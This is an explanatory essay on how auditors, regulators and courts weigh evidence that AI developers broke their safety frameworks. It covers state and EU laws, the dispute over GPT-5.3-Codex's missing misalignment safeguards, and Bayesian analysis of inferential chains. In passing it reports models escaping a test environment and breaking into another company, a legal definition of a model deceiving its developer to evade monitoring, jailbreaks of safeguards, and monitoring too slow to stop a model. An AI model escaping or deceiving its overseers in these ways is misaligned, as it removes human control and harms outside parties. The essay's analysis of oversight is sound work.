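# Weighing audit and incident evidence of whether AI developers met their safety obligations

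## Safety obligations, the people who check them, and the kinds of evidence

AI safety obligations are duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Broadly, a company must assess whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, apply safeguards, and report serious incidents. Companies first took on most of these duties voluntarily, in policies they could rewrite at will. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since put them into law. The central duty in the American statutes is unusual because companies choose their own safeguards. Each developer writes and publishes a safety framework, which says how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it will apply, and the law requires the developer to follow it.

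When a developer that has published a framework releases a new model, someone has to decide whether the developer followed the framework. That person almost never watched the release happen. They work from logs, test reports, chat messages and the memories of staff, which are usually incomplete and mostly held by the company whose conduct is in question.

### The duties and who enforces them

California's SB 53 came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the enacted text. The core duty, in section 22757.12, is that a "large frontier developer" must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The term covers a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which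 a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models that the company runs only internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

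New York and Illinois copied most of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the laws in a guide it updated on July 28, 2026. New York's RAISE Act requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour limit and adds a yearly independent audit. The EU's AI Act starts from a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and requires developers to assess and mitigate risks such as loss of control and help with weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to do this. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. It may also receive more requests for information than companies that signed, according to European guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

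The position in December 2026:

| Law | Dates | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State attorney general, by civil lawsuit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | State attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement |
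| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | State attorney general, by civil lawsuit; the state emergency agency for disclosure statements | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

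Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces the codified section, which gives the same figure for California. Illinois's figures come from the official text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the European ceiling.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists $1 million and $3 million as the penalties the attorney general can seek, down from $10 million and $30 million before the legislature amended the law. Another law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), describes fines as "starting at" $1 million, which would make that figure a minimum. This is probably loose wording, because the amendments brought the Act closer to California's, where $1 million is a maximum, and Illinois uses New York's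 two figures as maximums. The new state office can impose the separate daily penalty without a lawsuit, after notice and a hearing, under the section reprinted in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that year's revenue for any of them. The size of the total penalty therefore depends heavily on the number of violations, but the Act has no rule for counting them, so ten days without a promised safeguard could count as one violation or ten.

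Some duties come from agreements. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it reorganized its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation. It agreed to put safety ahead of shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and to keep a safety committee with the power to stop a release. The attorney general would enforce the agreement. No statute sets a fine for breaking one, and the usual remedy would be a court order to perform it.

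SB 53 also leaves older and more general laws in place, since its duties are "cumulative" with those under other law. The attorney general can therefore sue an AI developer as he would any other business. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

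Congress could still displace the state laws, but it had not done so by the end of November 2026. At that time, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement among the federal attempts to displace them, but no statute. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

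### Four deciders, four questions

An auditor, an incident investigator, a regulator and a court may all examine the same release. They can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each answers a different question.

The auditor reviews compliance by comparing what the developer did with what it said it would do in its framework. In Illinois, the auditor's report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied", along with any material deviations and the reasons for them. METR points out that the Illinois statute does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

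An incident investigator works backwards from an event to find out what happened, in what order, and why. Under the European Code of Practice, companies are expected to do this work themselves, and their incident reports must include a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events. An investigator can explain an incident without identifying any broken duty. A model may break out of its test environment at a company that followed its framework, because the framework was poor. Staff may also have skipped a required test in the week of an incident, but the test would not have caught the problem.

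A regulator has to decide whether to ask for more records, open a case, or leave the matter alone. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The reports may contain little detail. The state's reporting form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders who want to check the regulator's judgment will usually have to rely on other material.

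The court decides the narrower question of whether the party bringing the case has proved this particular violation, with evidence the rules allow, to the standard of proof that applies in that forum.

If a developer in Illinois ran a required test two days after release instead of before it, and the model passed, an auditor could fairly write that the developer substantially complied and list the late test as a deviation. The attorney general might think the matter too small for a lawsuit. But the penalty section of the Act does not include the word "substantially". It applies to any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and scales the fine to the severity of the violation. A judge might or might not read some tolerance into that wording. The favorable audit report would be evidence in the case, but it would not settle how the judge should read the Act.

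### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Take an invented developer whose framework says that staff will run a cyberattack test on the final version of every model before release. The dispute is about whether anyone ran the test on one particular model. Three items turn up:

- A deployment log, which the release software writes automatically. It has an entry for the final version on Monday at 22:10 and an entry for the public release on Wednesday at 14:02. It has no entry for the test.
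- Testimony from the engineer who handled the release. She says under oath that she switched the test off in the release software on Tuesday and never switched it back on.
- A chat message that a manager sent to the team on Tuesday: there is no time for the cyber test, skip it this once.

Direct evidence, if believed, establishes the disputed fact without further inference. The engineer's testimony is direct evidence that the test was off in the release software. Circumstantial evidence is evidence of another fact, from which someone must infer the disputed one. The manager's message is circumstantial evidence that the team skipped the test, because it shows only that the manager told them to, and they may not have done so.

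The log is direct evidence that the model went public on Wednesday at 14:02, because a reader who trusts the record doesn't need to infer anything further. It is circumstantial evidence that nobody ran the test, because the reader must also assume that the software would have logged one. That assumption may be false, since a security team could have run the test by hand on separate machines without creating a log entry.

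So whether a log is direct or circumstantial evidence depends on which fact someone wants to prove with it. The same is true of the engineer's testimony, which is direct evidence about the switch but circumstantial evidence about whether anyone in the company ran the test. For the chat message, even the tense of a verb matters. If the manager had written "we skipped the cyber test" on Thursday, the message would be direct evidence that they skipped it.

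### Probative value, admissibility and weight

Circumstantial evidence can be strong, though people often assume it is weak. Dismissing it is a serious mistake in AI cases, where most of the available records are machine-written and few show the disputed fact itself. With direct evidence, the decider doesn't have to infer the disputed fact from other facts, but must still judge whether to believe the source, and misjudging the source can be the greater risk.

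Evidence should be weighed by its probative value, which is how much it changes the probability of a fact that matters to the decision. The circumstantial item can have more probative value, as a hypothetical example shows. Before seeing any evidence, an auditor thinks staff are equally likely to have run the test or skipped it. The auditor knows from past releases that the software fails to record 1% of the tests that staff run and never records one they skipped. The missing entry therefore raises the probability that staff skipped the test from 50% to about 99%.

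The engineer's testimony is direct evidence from someone who was there, but on its own it is much weaker evidence than a gap in a log. The company dismissed her last month, and she is suing it. If a witness in her position would give this account nine times in ten when it is true and three times in ten when it is false, her testimony raises the auditor's confidence in it from 50% to 75%. This calculation ignores the chance that someone else ran the test by hand.

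The ranking depends on the error rates. If the software lost half of its test entries, the same gap would raise the auditor's probability to only about 67%, and the engineer would be the better source. Probative value also depends on what the parties dispute. The log is excellent evidence of the time of release, but that doesn't help resolve the dispute if the parties already agree on the time.

American courts take the same view of the two labels. California's standard civil jury instruction No. 202 uses the example of a jet plane. A witness who saw the plane cross the sky gives direct evidence that it did, while a witness who saw only its white trail gives indirect, or circumstantial, evidence. Under the instruction, "it makes no difference whether evidence is direct or indirect" as far as the law is concerned, and jurors should give each item whatever weight they think it deserves.

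Weight, in that sense, is how much a decider actually relies on an item. Admissibility is the separate, earlier question of whether a court may consider the item at all. The company's lawyers might object to the manager's message because the manager wrote it outside court and not under oath. If the judge excludes it, it counts for nothing in that trial, however telling it is. Even if the judge admits it, the jury may give it little weight, perhaps because the manager often wrote such things and relented a day later.

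Auditors and incident investigators have no judge to exclude evidence for them. They can use the message as soon as they find it, along with unsworn interviews and second-hand accounts, but they must decide for themselves how much to discount each one. An attorney general who later tries to prove in court that the same test was skipped may be unable to use some of the evidence that convinced the auditor.

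## Turning an obligation into facts that can be proved

Anyone collecting evidence that a developer broke a duty must first work out which facts would amount to breaking it. Lawyers call these facts the elements of a violation. Each element must be something that can be true or false, and whoever alleges the violation has to prove all of them.

The invented developer in the last section promised that staff would run a cyberattack test on the final version of every model before release. To find that it broke this promise, an auditor must establish that the promise was part of the framework in force that Wednesday, that it covered this model, and that nobody ran the test on the final version before 14:02. Suppose staff ran the test on Sunday. According to the log, the final version dates from Monday night, so the developer still broke its promise by testing only an earlier version, which an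 auditor who checked only whether staff had tested the model would miss.

### Four types of duty

Some duties require a developer to act, such as by running a test, publishing a document or filing a report. Compliance with these can usually be proved directly, because the act tends to leave a record. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, and the timestamps of the report and the release show whether it did. An omission is harder to prove because it leaves no record of its own, although a witness or an admission can still prove it directly.

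Even a deadline can be hard to apply. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident run from "discovering" it, which the Act does not define. If an engineer sees an odd alert on June 1, and her manager works out on June 12 what it meant, a report on June 20 is either on time or four days late. So the investigator needs evidence of what people knew and when, as well as the filing date. The investigator must also establish that the event was a critical safety incident. Most of the Act's definition requires actual death, injury or other harm, but one part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and no log records whether a deception meets that test.

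Other duties require a developer to achieve a result, usually to keep a risk low. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a High level of dangerous capability until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". A risk is a probability, which nobody can observe directly. A year without a catastrophe after release proves little about that risk, because even a release with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would cause none 99 times in 100.

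The decider therefore has to infer the risk from tests, and people can draw opposite conclusions from the same tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is the safety report for a coding model released that February. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk sufficiently minimized, partly because such jailbreaks are hard to find and partly because its monitoring might catch people who used them. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, takes the ten hours as a sign that OpenAI was far behind on more elaborate attacks.

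A duty to take reasonable care concerns a company's conduct, judged by which dangers a careful company would have foreseen and what it would have done about them. SB 53 has no general duty of this kind. The Legislature wrote in the opening findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but it did not include due care in the list of duties.

More general laws can raise similar questions. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a July incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing,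 according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Records and witnesses could directly prove parts of such a case, such as that an engineer warned about a flaw on a particular day. The decider has to infer from those parts whether a careful company would then have stopped the test, which is a matter of judgment.

Duties to speak truthfully have some elements that are easy to prove and others that are hard. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, and it is easy to prove that a company made such a statement if the company published it. Proving the statement false requires proving the underlying facts, so disproving a company's claim that it ran every required test means checking the logs.

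The Act exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Both conditions must hold, so a company that honestly believed an unreasonable statement is not exempt. The speaker can testify to their own good faith, but has a reason to claim it even if it is untrue. Better evidence of what the speaker believed will often be what they had read or heard before making the statement.

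Knowledge and intent have to be proved only if the terms of the duty include them. The reporting deadline depends on what the company had discovered, and the exemption for honest statements depends on what the speaker believed. Whether a company took reasonable care also depends on what it should have known, so ignorance is a poor defense if a careful company would have checked.

The duty to comply with a framework, as written, does not depend on the developer's state of mind. An analysis by the California Legislature likewise says the penalty applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework". On that wording, a company that skips a required test breaks the Act even if it does so by accident. A manager's message planning the omission would still be useful as evidence that the test was skipped.

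### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within a week of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification "should have triggered misalignment safeguards", which protect against the model itself, for example if it deceives its developers or sabotages their research. OpenAI did put in place separate safeguards against outsiders misusing the model.

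The accusation depends on a clause in the Preparedness Framework about models OpenAI uses internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary, says a High cyber rating triggers security controls, misuse safeguards for external deployment, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The summary qualifies this with "probably", which may mean its writer also found the clause unclear.

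In a note at the end of the system card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the clause was ambiguous and could seem to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a High cyber model. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

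*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the same answer to the accusation. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and that it should have cleared up any doubt about the rules before the release.

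It is also unclear which document the Act bound OpenAI to follow. Besides the Preparedness Framework, the company has published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI had already adopted that second document by February to satisfy the Act, breaking the Preparedness Framework might not have broken the law. OpenAI did not make this argument in the replies that Nolan reported.

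| Element | Evidence | In dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 applied to OpenAI and this model | OpenAI's statement that it complied with the Act | Not publicly |
| The Preparedness Framework was the document the Act bound OpenAI to follow | Both sides argued from it; OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework | Not publicly |
| OpenAI classified the model as High for cybersecurity | The system card (direct) | No |
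| OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale | The system card describes a "large-scale monitoring system" over internal Codex use (circumstantial) | Not publicly |
| A High cyber rating is enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards | The text of the clause; OpenAI's note about what it meant | Yes |
| The model had long-range autonomy (needed only if OpenAI reads the clause correctly) | Test results that point both ways (circumstantial) | Yes |
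| OpenAI did not have the required safeguards in place | OpenAI's statement that its monitoring fell short | OpenAI says it did not need them |

The evidence for the last element comes from OpenAI, which wrote in the system card that it monitored internal use of the model asynchronously, meaning the checks did not happen in time to stop the model. It added that this monitoring did not protect against harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the internal document it uses to justify its safeguards. That is close to an admission, but it covers only the monitoring, and OpenAI may have had other protections.

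### Facts or meaning

If the Midas Project reads the clause correctly, little is left to investigate, because OpenAI announced the High rating and nearly conceded that the safeguards were missing. An auditor might want to know how many staff used the model, but nobody would need to measure its autonomy.

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on the model's autonomy, and the evidence for that is mixed. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company. It was also no better than its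 predecessor at diagnosing problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects.

More testing alone would not settle this, because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work in a computer's command line. According to the LessWrong review, the model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for the previous model. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether 77.3% counts as long-range autonomy. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it took the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards. The review argues that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to both capabilities.

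So the dispute was mainly about what the text meant, which further evidence about the model cannot settle. Early drafts of the clause might help by showing what its writers intended, as might staff messages about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards. A judge would also have to decide how much a company's private intention counts when the public has only the published words.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument so far. Calvin and the LessWrong review both call the clause clear, and OpenAI claims only that it is ambiguous. OpenAI's note could also create a separate problem, because SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI arguably had to publish a revised framework if the note added a condition that the clause did not contain, but not if the note only explained what the clause already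 meant.

No authority has publicly decided the matter. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. IBTimes UK's account of the state's November lawsuit does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that the argument resumed after the Hugging Face incident. The models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days, and the Midas Project's founder said that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy. This is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models in July were the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system. It is more relevant to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also rated High for cybersecurity. If that model has long-range autonomy, then even under OpenAI's reading the safeguards are required for large-scale internal use,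 and records can show whether they were in place.

### Wordings that make a duty checkable

The disputed clause would have been much easier to check if it had read something like: "Before more than 100 employees use a model that we have rated High for cybersecurity, we will turn on monitoring that can block its actions as they happen, and the head of security will record the date. This applies unless the model scores below 40% on the attached autonomy test." The numbers are invented, but each part can be checked against a record: the rating decision, the list of employees with access, the monitoring settings, the signed entry and the test report. Under the last sentence, the safeguards apply by default if nobody has run the test.

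Vague thresholds cause the same problem at the Critical level, where OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. One way of reaching that level requires a model to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". After the Hugging Face incident, several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed the line, but the Midas Project's founder conceded that this phrase left room for dispute. The flaws in that attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. If OpenAI had listed which kinds of flaw count, and how many of each, the dispute would have been only about what the models did.

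A verb can be vague too. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require "monitoring" of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins. OpenAI's asynchronous checks on GPT-5.3-Codex would count as monitoring in the ordinary sense, though the company thought them inadequate for internal deployment risks. A law that used the word would need to state how much activity the developer must monitor, how soon someone must see an alert, and who can stop the model.

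Making an obligation more precise can make it easier to check but less informative about risk. OpenAI could replace "sufficiently minimized" with a promise that its Safety Advisory Group, the committee that oversees the framework, will approve each release in writing. Anyone with the minutes could check that, but the committee might have been wrong to approve the release. It makes more sense to keep the promise about risk and add specific tests and deadlines, so that at least part of the commitment can be proved directly.

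Developers also have a reason to avoid precise wording. The LessWrong review points out that SB 53 in effect punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects, so the developer largely decides how much detail to give. New York's requirement for a more detailed framework may leave less room for vague wording.

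## How the length of an inferential chain affects the value of evidence

An inferential chain is the series of steps that leads from a record or statement to the disputed fact. Evidence about a skipped safety test often involves several steps. For example, a group of machines stands idle, a program logs it, an engineer summarizes the log, and a compliance officer quotes the summary in a memo. Each step can introduce an error, so the memo is worth less to an auditor than the log. The difference in value depends mostly on how often each step produces a false report that something happened.

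### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The gap in the release log had a ratio of 100 (1 / 0.01), and the dismissed engineer's testimony had a ratio of 3 (0.9 / 0.3).

Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, combines the ratio with what the decider believed beforehand. He uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

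odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one converts them back to a probability.

In one of Lempert's examples, a juror thinks the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, so the odds of guilt are 1. The juror then learns that the culprit left type A blood at the scene and that the defendant has type A blood, as do half of the possible suspects. A match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a 50% chance if he is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. This raises the odds of guilt to 2 and the probability to 67%. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged, and Lempert calls it logically irrelevant.

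Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters in this calculation, so a fact can be useful even if it is rare under both accounts. Lempert imagines an assault case in which one in 500 assailants is a heroin addict, compared with one in 1,000 people who never assault anyone. Learning that the defendant is an addict still doubles the odds that he committed the assault.

### What each link costs

Suppose the auditor is again trying to find out whether the invented developer's staff skipped the cyberattack test, which normally runs on one group of machines. If staff skipped the test, there is a 90% chance that those machines stood idle in the days before release. The chance is not 100% because another team might have borrowed them. If staff ran the test, there is a 10% chance that the machines stood idle, because staff might have run it elsewhere. Someone who saw the machines idle would have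 evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the test having been skipped.

The auditor has only a usage log. Its hit rate, h, is the probability that it shows idle machines when they were idle. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it shows idle machines when they were busy. There are two ways to get a log that shows idle machines: they were idle and the log was right, or they were busy and the log was wrong. Write H for the claim that staff skipped the test, and P(A | B) for the probability of A if B is true. Adding the two possibilities gives:

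P(report | H) = h × P(event | H) + f × (1 − P(event | H))

which simplifies to:

P(report | H) = f + (h − f) × P(event | H)

The same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the probability of the report if staff ran the test. Dividing the probability under H by this one gives the report's likelihood ratio. This is a simple case of the equations in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982), where "cascaded" inference means reasoning that reaches the disputed fact through intermediate ones.

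If the log has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the probability that it shows idle machines is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 if staff skipped the test, and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17 if they ran it. The ratio is about 4.3, less than half the ratio of 9 for someone watching the machines. The engineer's summary describes the log, so its probabilities come from the same formula, with 0.73 and 0.17 in place of 0.9 and 0.1. The memo's probabilities are calculated from the summary's in the same way. The table gives every link the same error rates and starts from a 20% probability that staff skipped the test.

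| What the auditor has | Probability if staff skipped the test | Probability if staff ran it | Likelihood ratio | Auditor's new probability that staff skipped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct view of the idle machines | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 69% |
| The usage log | 0.73 | 0.17 | 4.3 | 52% |
| The engineer's summary of the log | 0.61 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 41% |
| The memo quoting the summary | 0.53 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 34% |

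Each link multiplies the gap between the two probabilities by h − f, which is 0.7 here. After enough links of this quality, the last document would mention idle machines about a third of the time regardless of what staff had done, so reading it would be pointless.

Now suppose a member of the release team tells the auditor that nobody ran the test. Her statement is direct evidence, but people in her position would say this only 60% of the time when it was true, because some would protect their colleagues, and 20% of the time when it was false, because some would not have heard about a test run elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the auditor's probability that nobody ran the test from 20% to 43%. The log is circumstantial, but it is better evidence because it raises the probability to 52%. The engineer's summary raises it to 41%, so it is slightly weaker evidence than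 her statement.

### Why false alarms matter most

An auditor who could improve only one thing about the log would gain most by lowering its false-alarm rate, f. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the log's ratio from 4.3 to 8.1, while increasing the hit rate from 0.8 to 1 raises it only to 4.8.

A report's likelihood ratio cannot exceed h/f, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It reaches this limit when the reported event always happens if staff skipped the test and never happens if they ran it, because the probability of the report is then h if they skipped it and f if they ran it. For the original log, the limit is 8. A perfect hit rate would raise it to 10, while the lower false-alarm rate raises it to 80.

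Every link has such a ceiling, and the value of the whole chain cannot exceed the lowest one. Schum and Martin found that a weak link does the same damage wherever it sits, as long as the errors at each link depend only on the link before. This is only roughly true in the formula above, because misses and false alarms can have different rates. A low false-alarm rate helps slightly more at the last link than at the first. If the log has a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and the engineer's summary has one of 0.1, the summary's ratio is 3.7. If the two rates are swapped, it is 4.1.

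Rare events are a bigger problem. Suppose an employee would complain in writing about the test 9% of the time if staff had skipped it, and 1% of the time if they had run it. If the auditor sees the complaint directly, its ratio is 9, the same as for the idle machines. But if the auditor hears of it from a source with the usual hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.1, the ratio drops to 1.5, because most such reports would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001 to bring the ratio back to 8.1. Lempert's point that only the ratio matters therefore applies to evidence the decider can see for certain. Schum and Martin show that when the decider relies on a source, the rarity of the event matters too, and a rarer event generally needs a more credible source.

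### Sources with a stake in the answer

These calculations assume that the error rates are the same whether or not staff skipped the test. That is reasonable for a usage log, but much less so for an employee of the developer. Schum and Martin's general equation lets the error rates differ by using a separate hit rate and false-alarm rate for each case.

The difference can reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose the developer tells the auditor that the machines were idle. If staff ran the test elsewhere, the developer has good reason to mention idle machines and explain them, so it makes this statement 90% of the time when the machines were idle and 10% of the time when they were busy. If staff skipped the test, the developer would rather keep quiet, so it makes the statement only 10% of the time when the machines were idle and 2% of the time when they were busy. The statement then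 has a probability of 0.092 if staff skipped the test and 0.18 if they ran it, a ratio of about 0.5. The statement makes it more likely that the machines were idle, and idle machines make it more likely that staff skipped the test. Yet the statement makes it less likely that staff skipped the test, and the auditor should lower the probability that they did from 20% to 11%.

Schum and Martin call this a failure of transitivity. It can happen when errors at one link depend on something further up the chain, and anyone who checks the links one at a time will miss it.

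A source's stake in the outcome can also make its evidence more valuable. A company has little reason to admit a failing that did not happen, so its false-alarm rate for admissions is low, which raises the maximum value of its admission as evidence. OpenAI's statement that its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex fell short is therefore much better evidence than the same claim from a critic. Similarly, Schum and Martin say that a witness who saw little but was reluctant to speak can be worth as much as a sharp observer who was eager to.

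### Corroboration

The likelihood ratios of independent items of evidence multiply. Suppose the auditor has the engineer's summary of the usage log, with a ratio of 2.8, and an accountant's summary of the purchase ledger, which shows no payment to the firm that normally scores the test. If the accountant's summary also has a ratio of 2.8, the two together have a ratio of about 7.8. That raises the auditor's probability from 20% to 66%, higher than the log alone would raise it.

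Two items of evidence are independent here if, once someone knows whether staff skipped the test, learning of one item does not change how likely they think the other is. The usage log and the purchase ledger might meet that condition, because they record different events and come from different software.

Two engineers' summaries of the same usage log are not independent, because an error in the log will probably appear in both. With the error rates used so far, their joint likelihood ratio is 4.0, rather than the 7.8 it would be if they were independent. Even a hundred such summaries could not raise it above 4.3, the ratio of the log itself.

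Two reports can also be partly independent. Suppose one engineer summarizes the usage log and another summarizes the electricity meter for the same machines. Their errors are independent, so the second summary strengthens the evidence that the machines were idle. But both summaries depend on the same inference from idle machines to a skipped test, which would be wrong if staff ran the test elsewhere. The joint ratio is 5.7, and further proof that the machines were idle could not raise it above 9.

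Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived ratios of this kind for any number of unreliable sources that agree or conflict about one event. The practical difficulty is spotting a shared source. A dashboard, an incident report and a regulatory filing can look like three independent pieces of evidence when the developer produced all of them from one database.

People tend to double-count testimony that repeats what another witness has said. Schum and Martin gave 20 students at Rice University written evidence from 12 invented felony cases and collected more than 16,000 numerical judgments over five and a half weeks. In four places, two witnesses of about equal credibility testified to the same thing. When the students rated each witness's testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about the same weight as the first, between 84% and 116% of it by the slope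 of the fitted line. They should have given the second witness less weight, because someone who mostly believes the first witness learns little from the second.

The students then judged the parts separately, such as how likely the witness was to give this testimony if it were true, and the researchers combined the answers with their formulas. The second witness's weight fell to between 17% and 66% of the first's. In the overall ratings, some students treated contradictory testimony as corroboration.

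The study used a small group of undergraduates reading transcripts, and it measured consistency rather than accuracy because nobody knows the correct weight of invented testimony. Still, the effect was in the same direction in all four comparisons. An auditor can get the benefit with little effort by asking where each new item came from and what it would have looked like if the claim were false.

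### Drawing the links

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore drew charts of the evidence in a case in the early twentieth century. The disputed fact goes at the top, the items that the decider can actually see or hear go at the bottom, and every line between them is an inference. A much simplified chart of the invented case looks like this:

```
Staff skipped the cyberattack test
├── The test machines stood idle
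│   │     (but: staff may have run the test elsewhere)
│   └── The usage log shows idle machines
│       │     (but: the log is sometimes wrong)
│       ├── First engineer's summary of the log
│       └── Second engineer's summary of the log
├── The developer paid no outside firm to score a test
│   └── Accountant's summary of the purchase ledger
└── A member of the release team says nobody ran it
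```

The double counting is now easy to see, because both engineers' summaries connect to the rest of the argument only through the log. Each note in brackets gives the other side's explanation for a particular line. If a developer shows that the log is unreliable, it weakens both summaries but not the evidence from the ledger or the witness.

Some evidence bears only on the strength of an inferential link. For example, checking how often the log misreports idle machines affects how much weight the log deserves, but isn't itself evidence of whether staff ran the cyberattack test. Schum and Martin call this ancillary evidence and suggest that Wigmore could have simplified some of his very complex charts by separating it from the other evidence.

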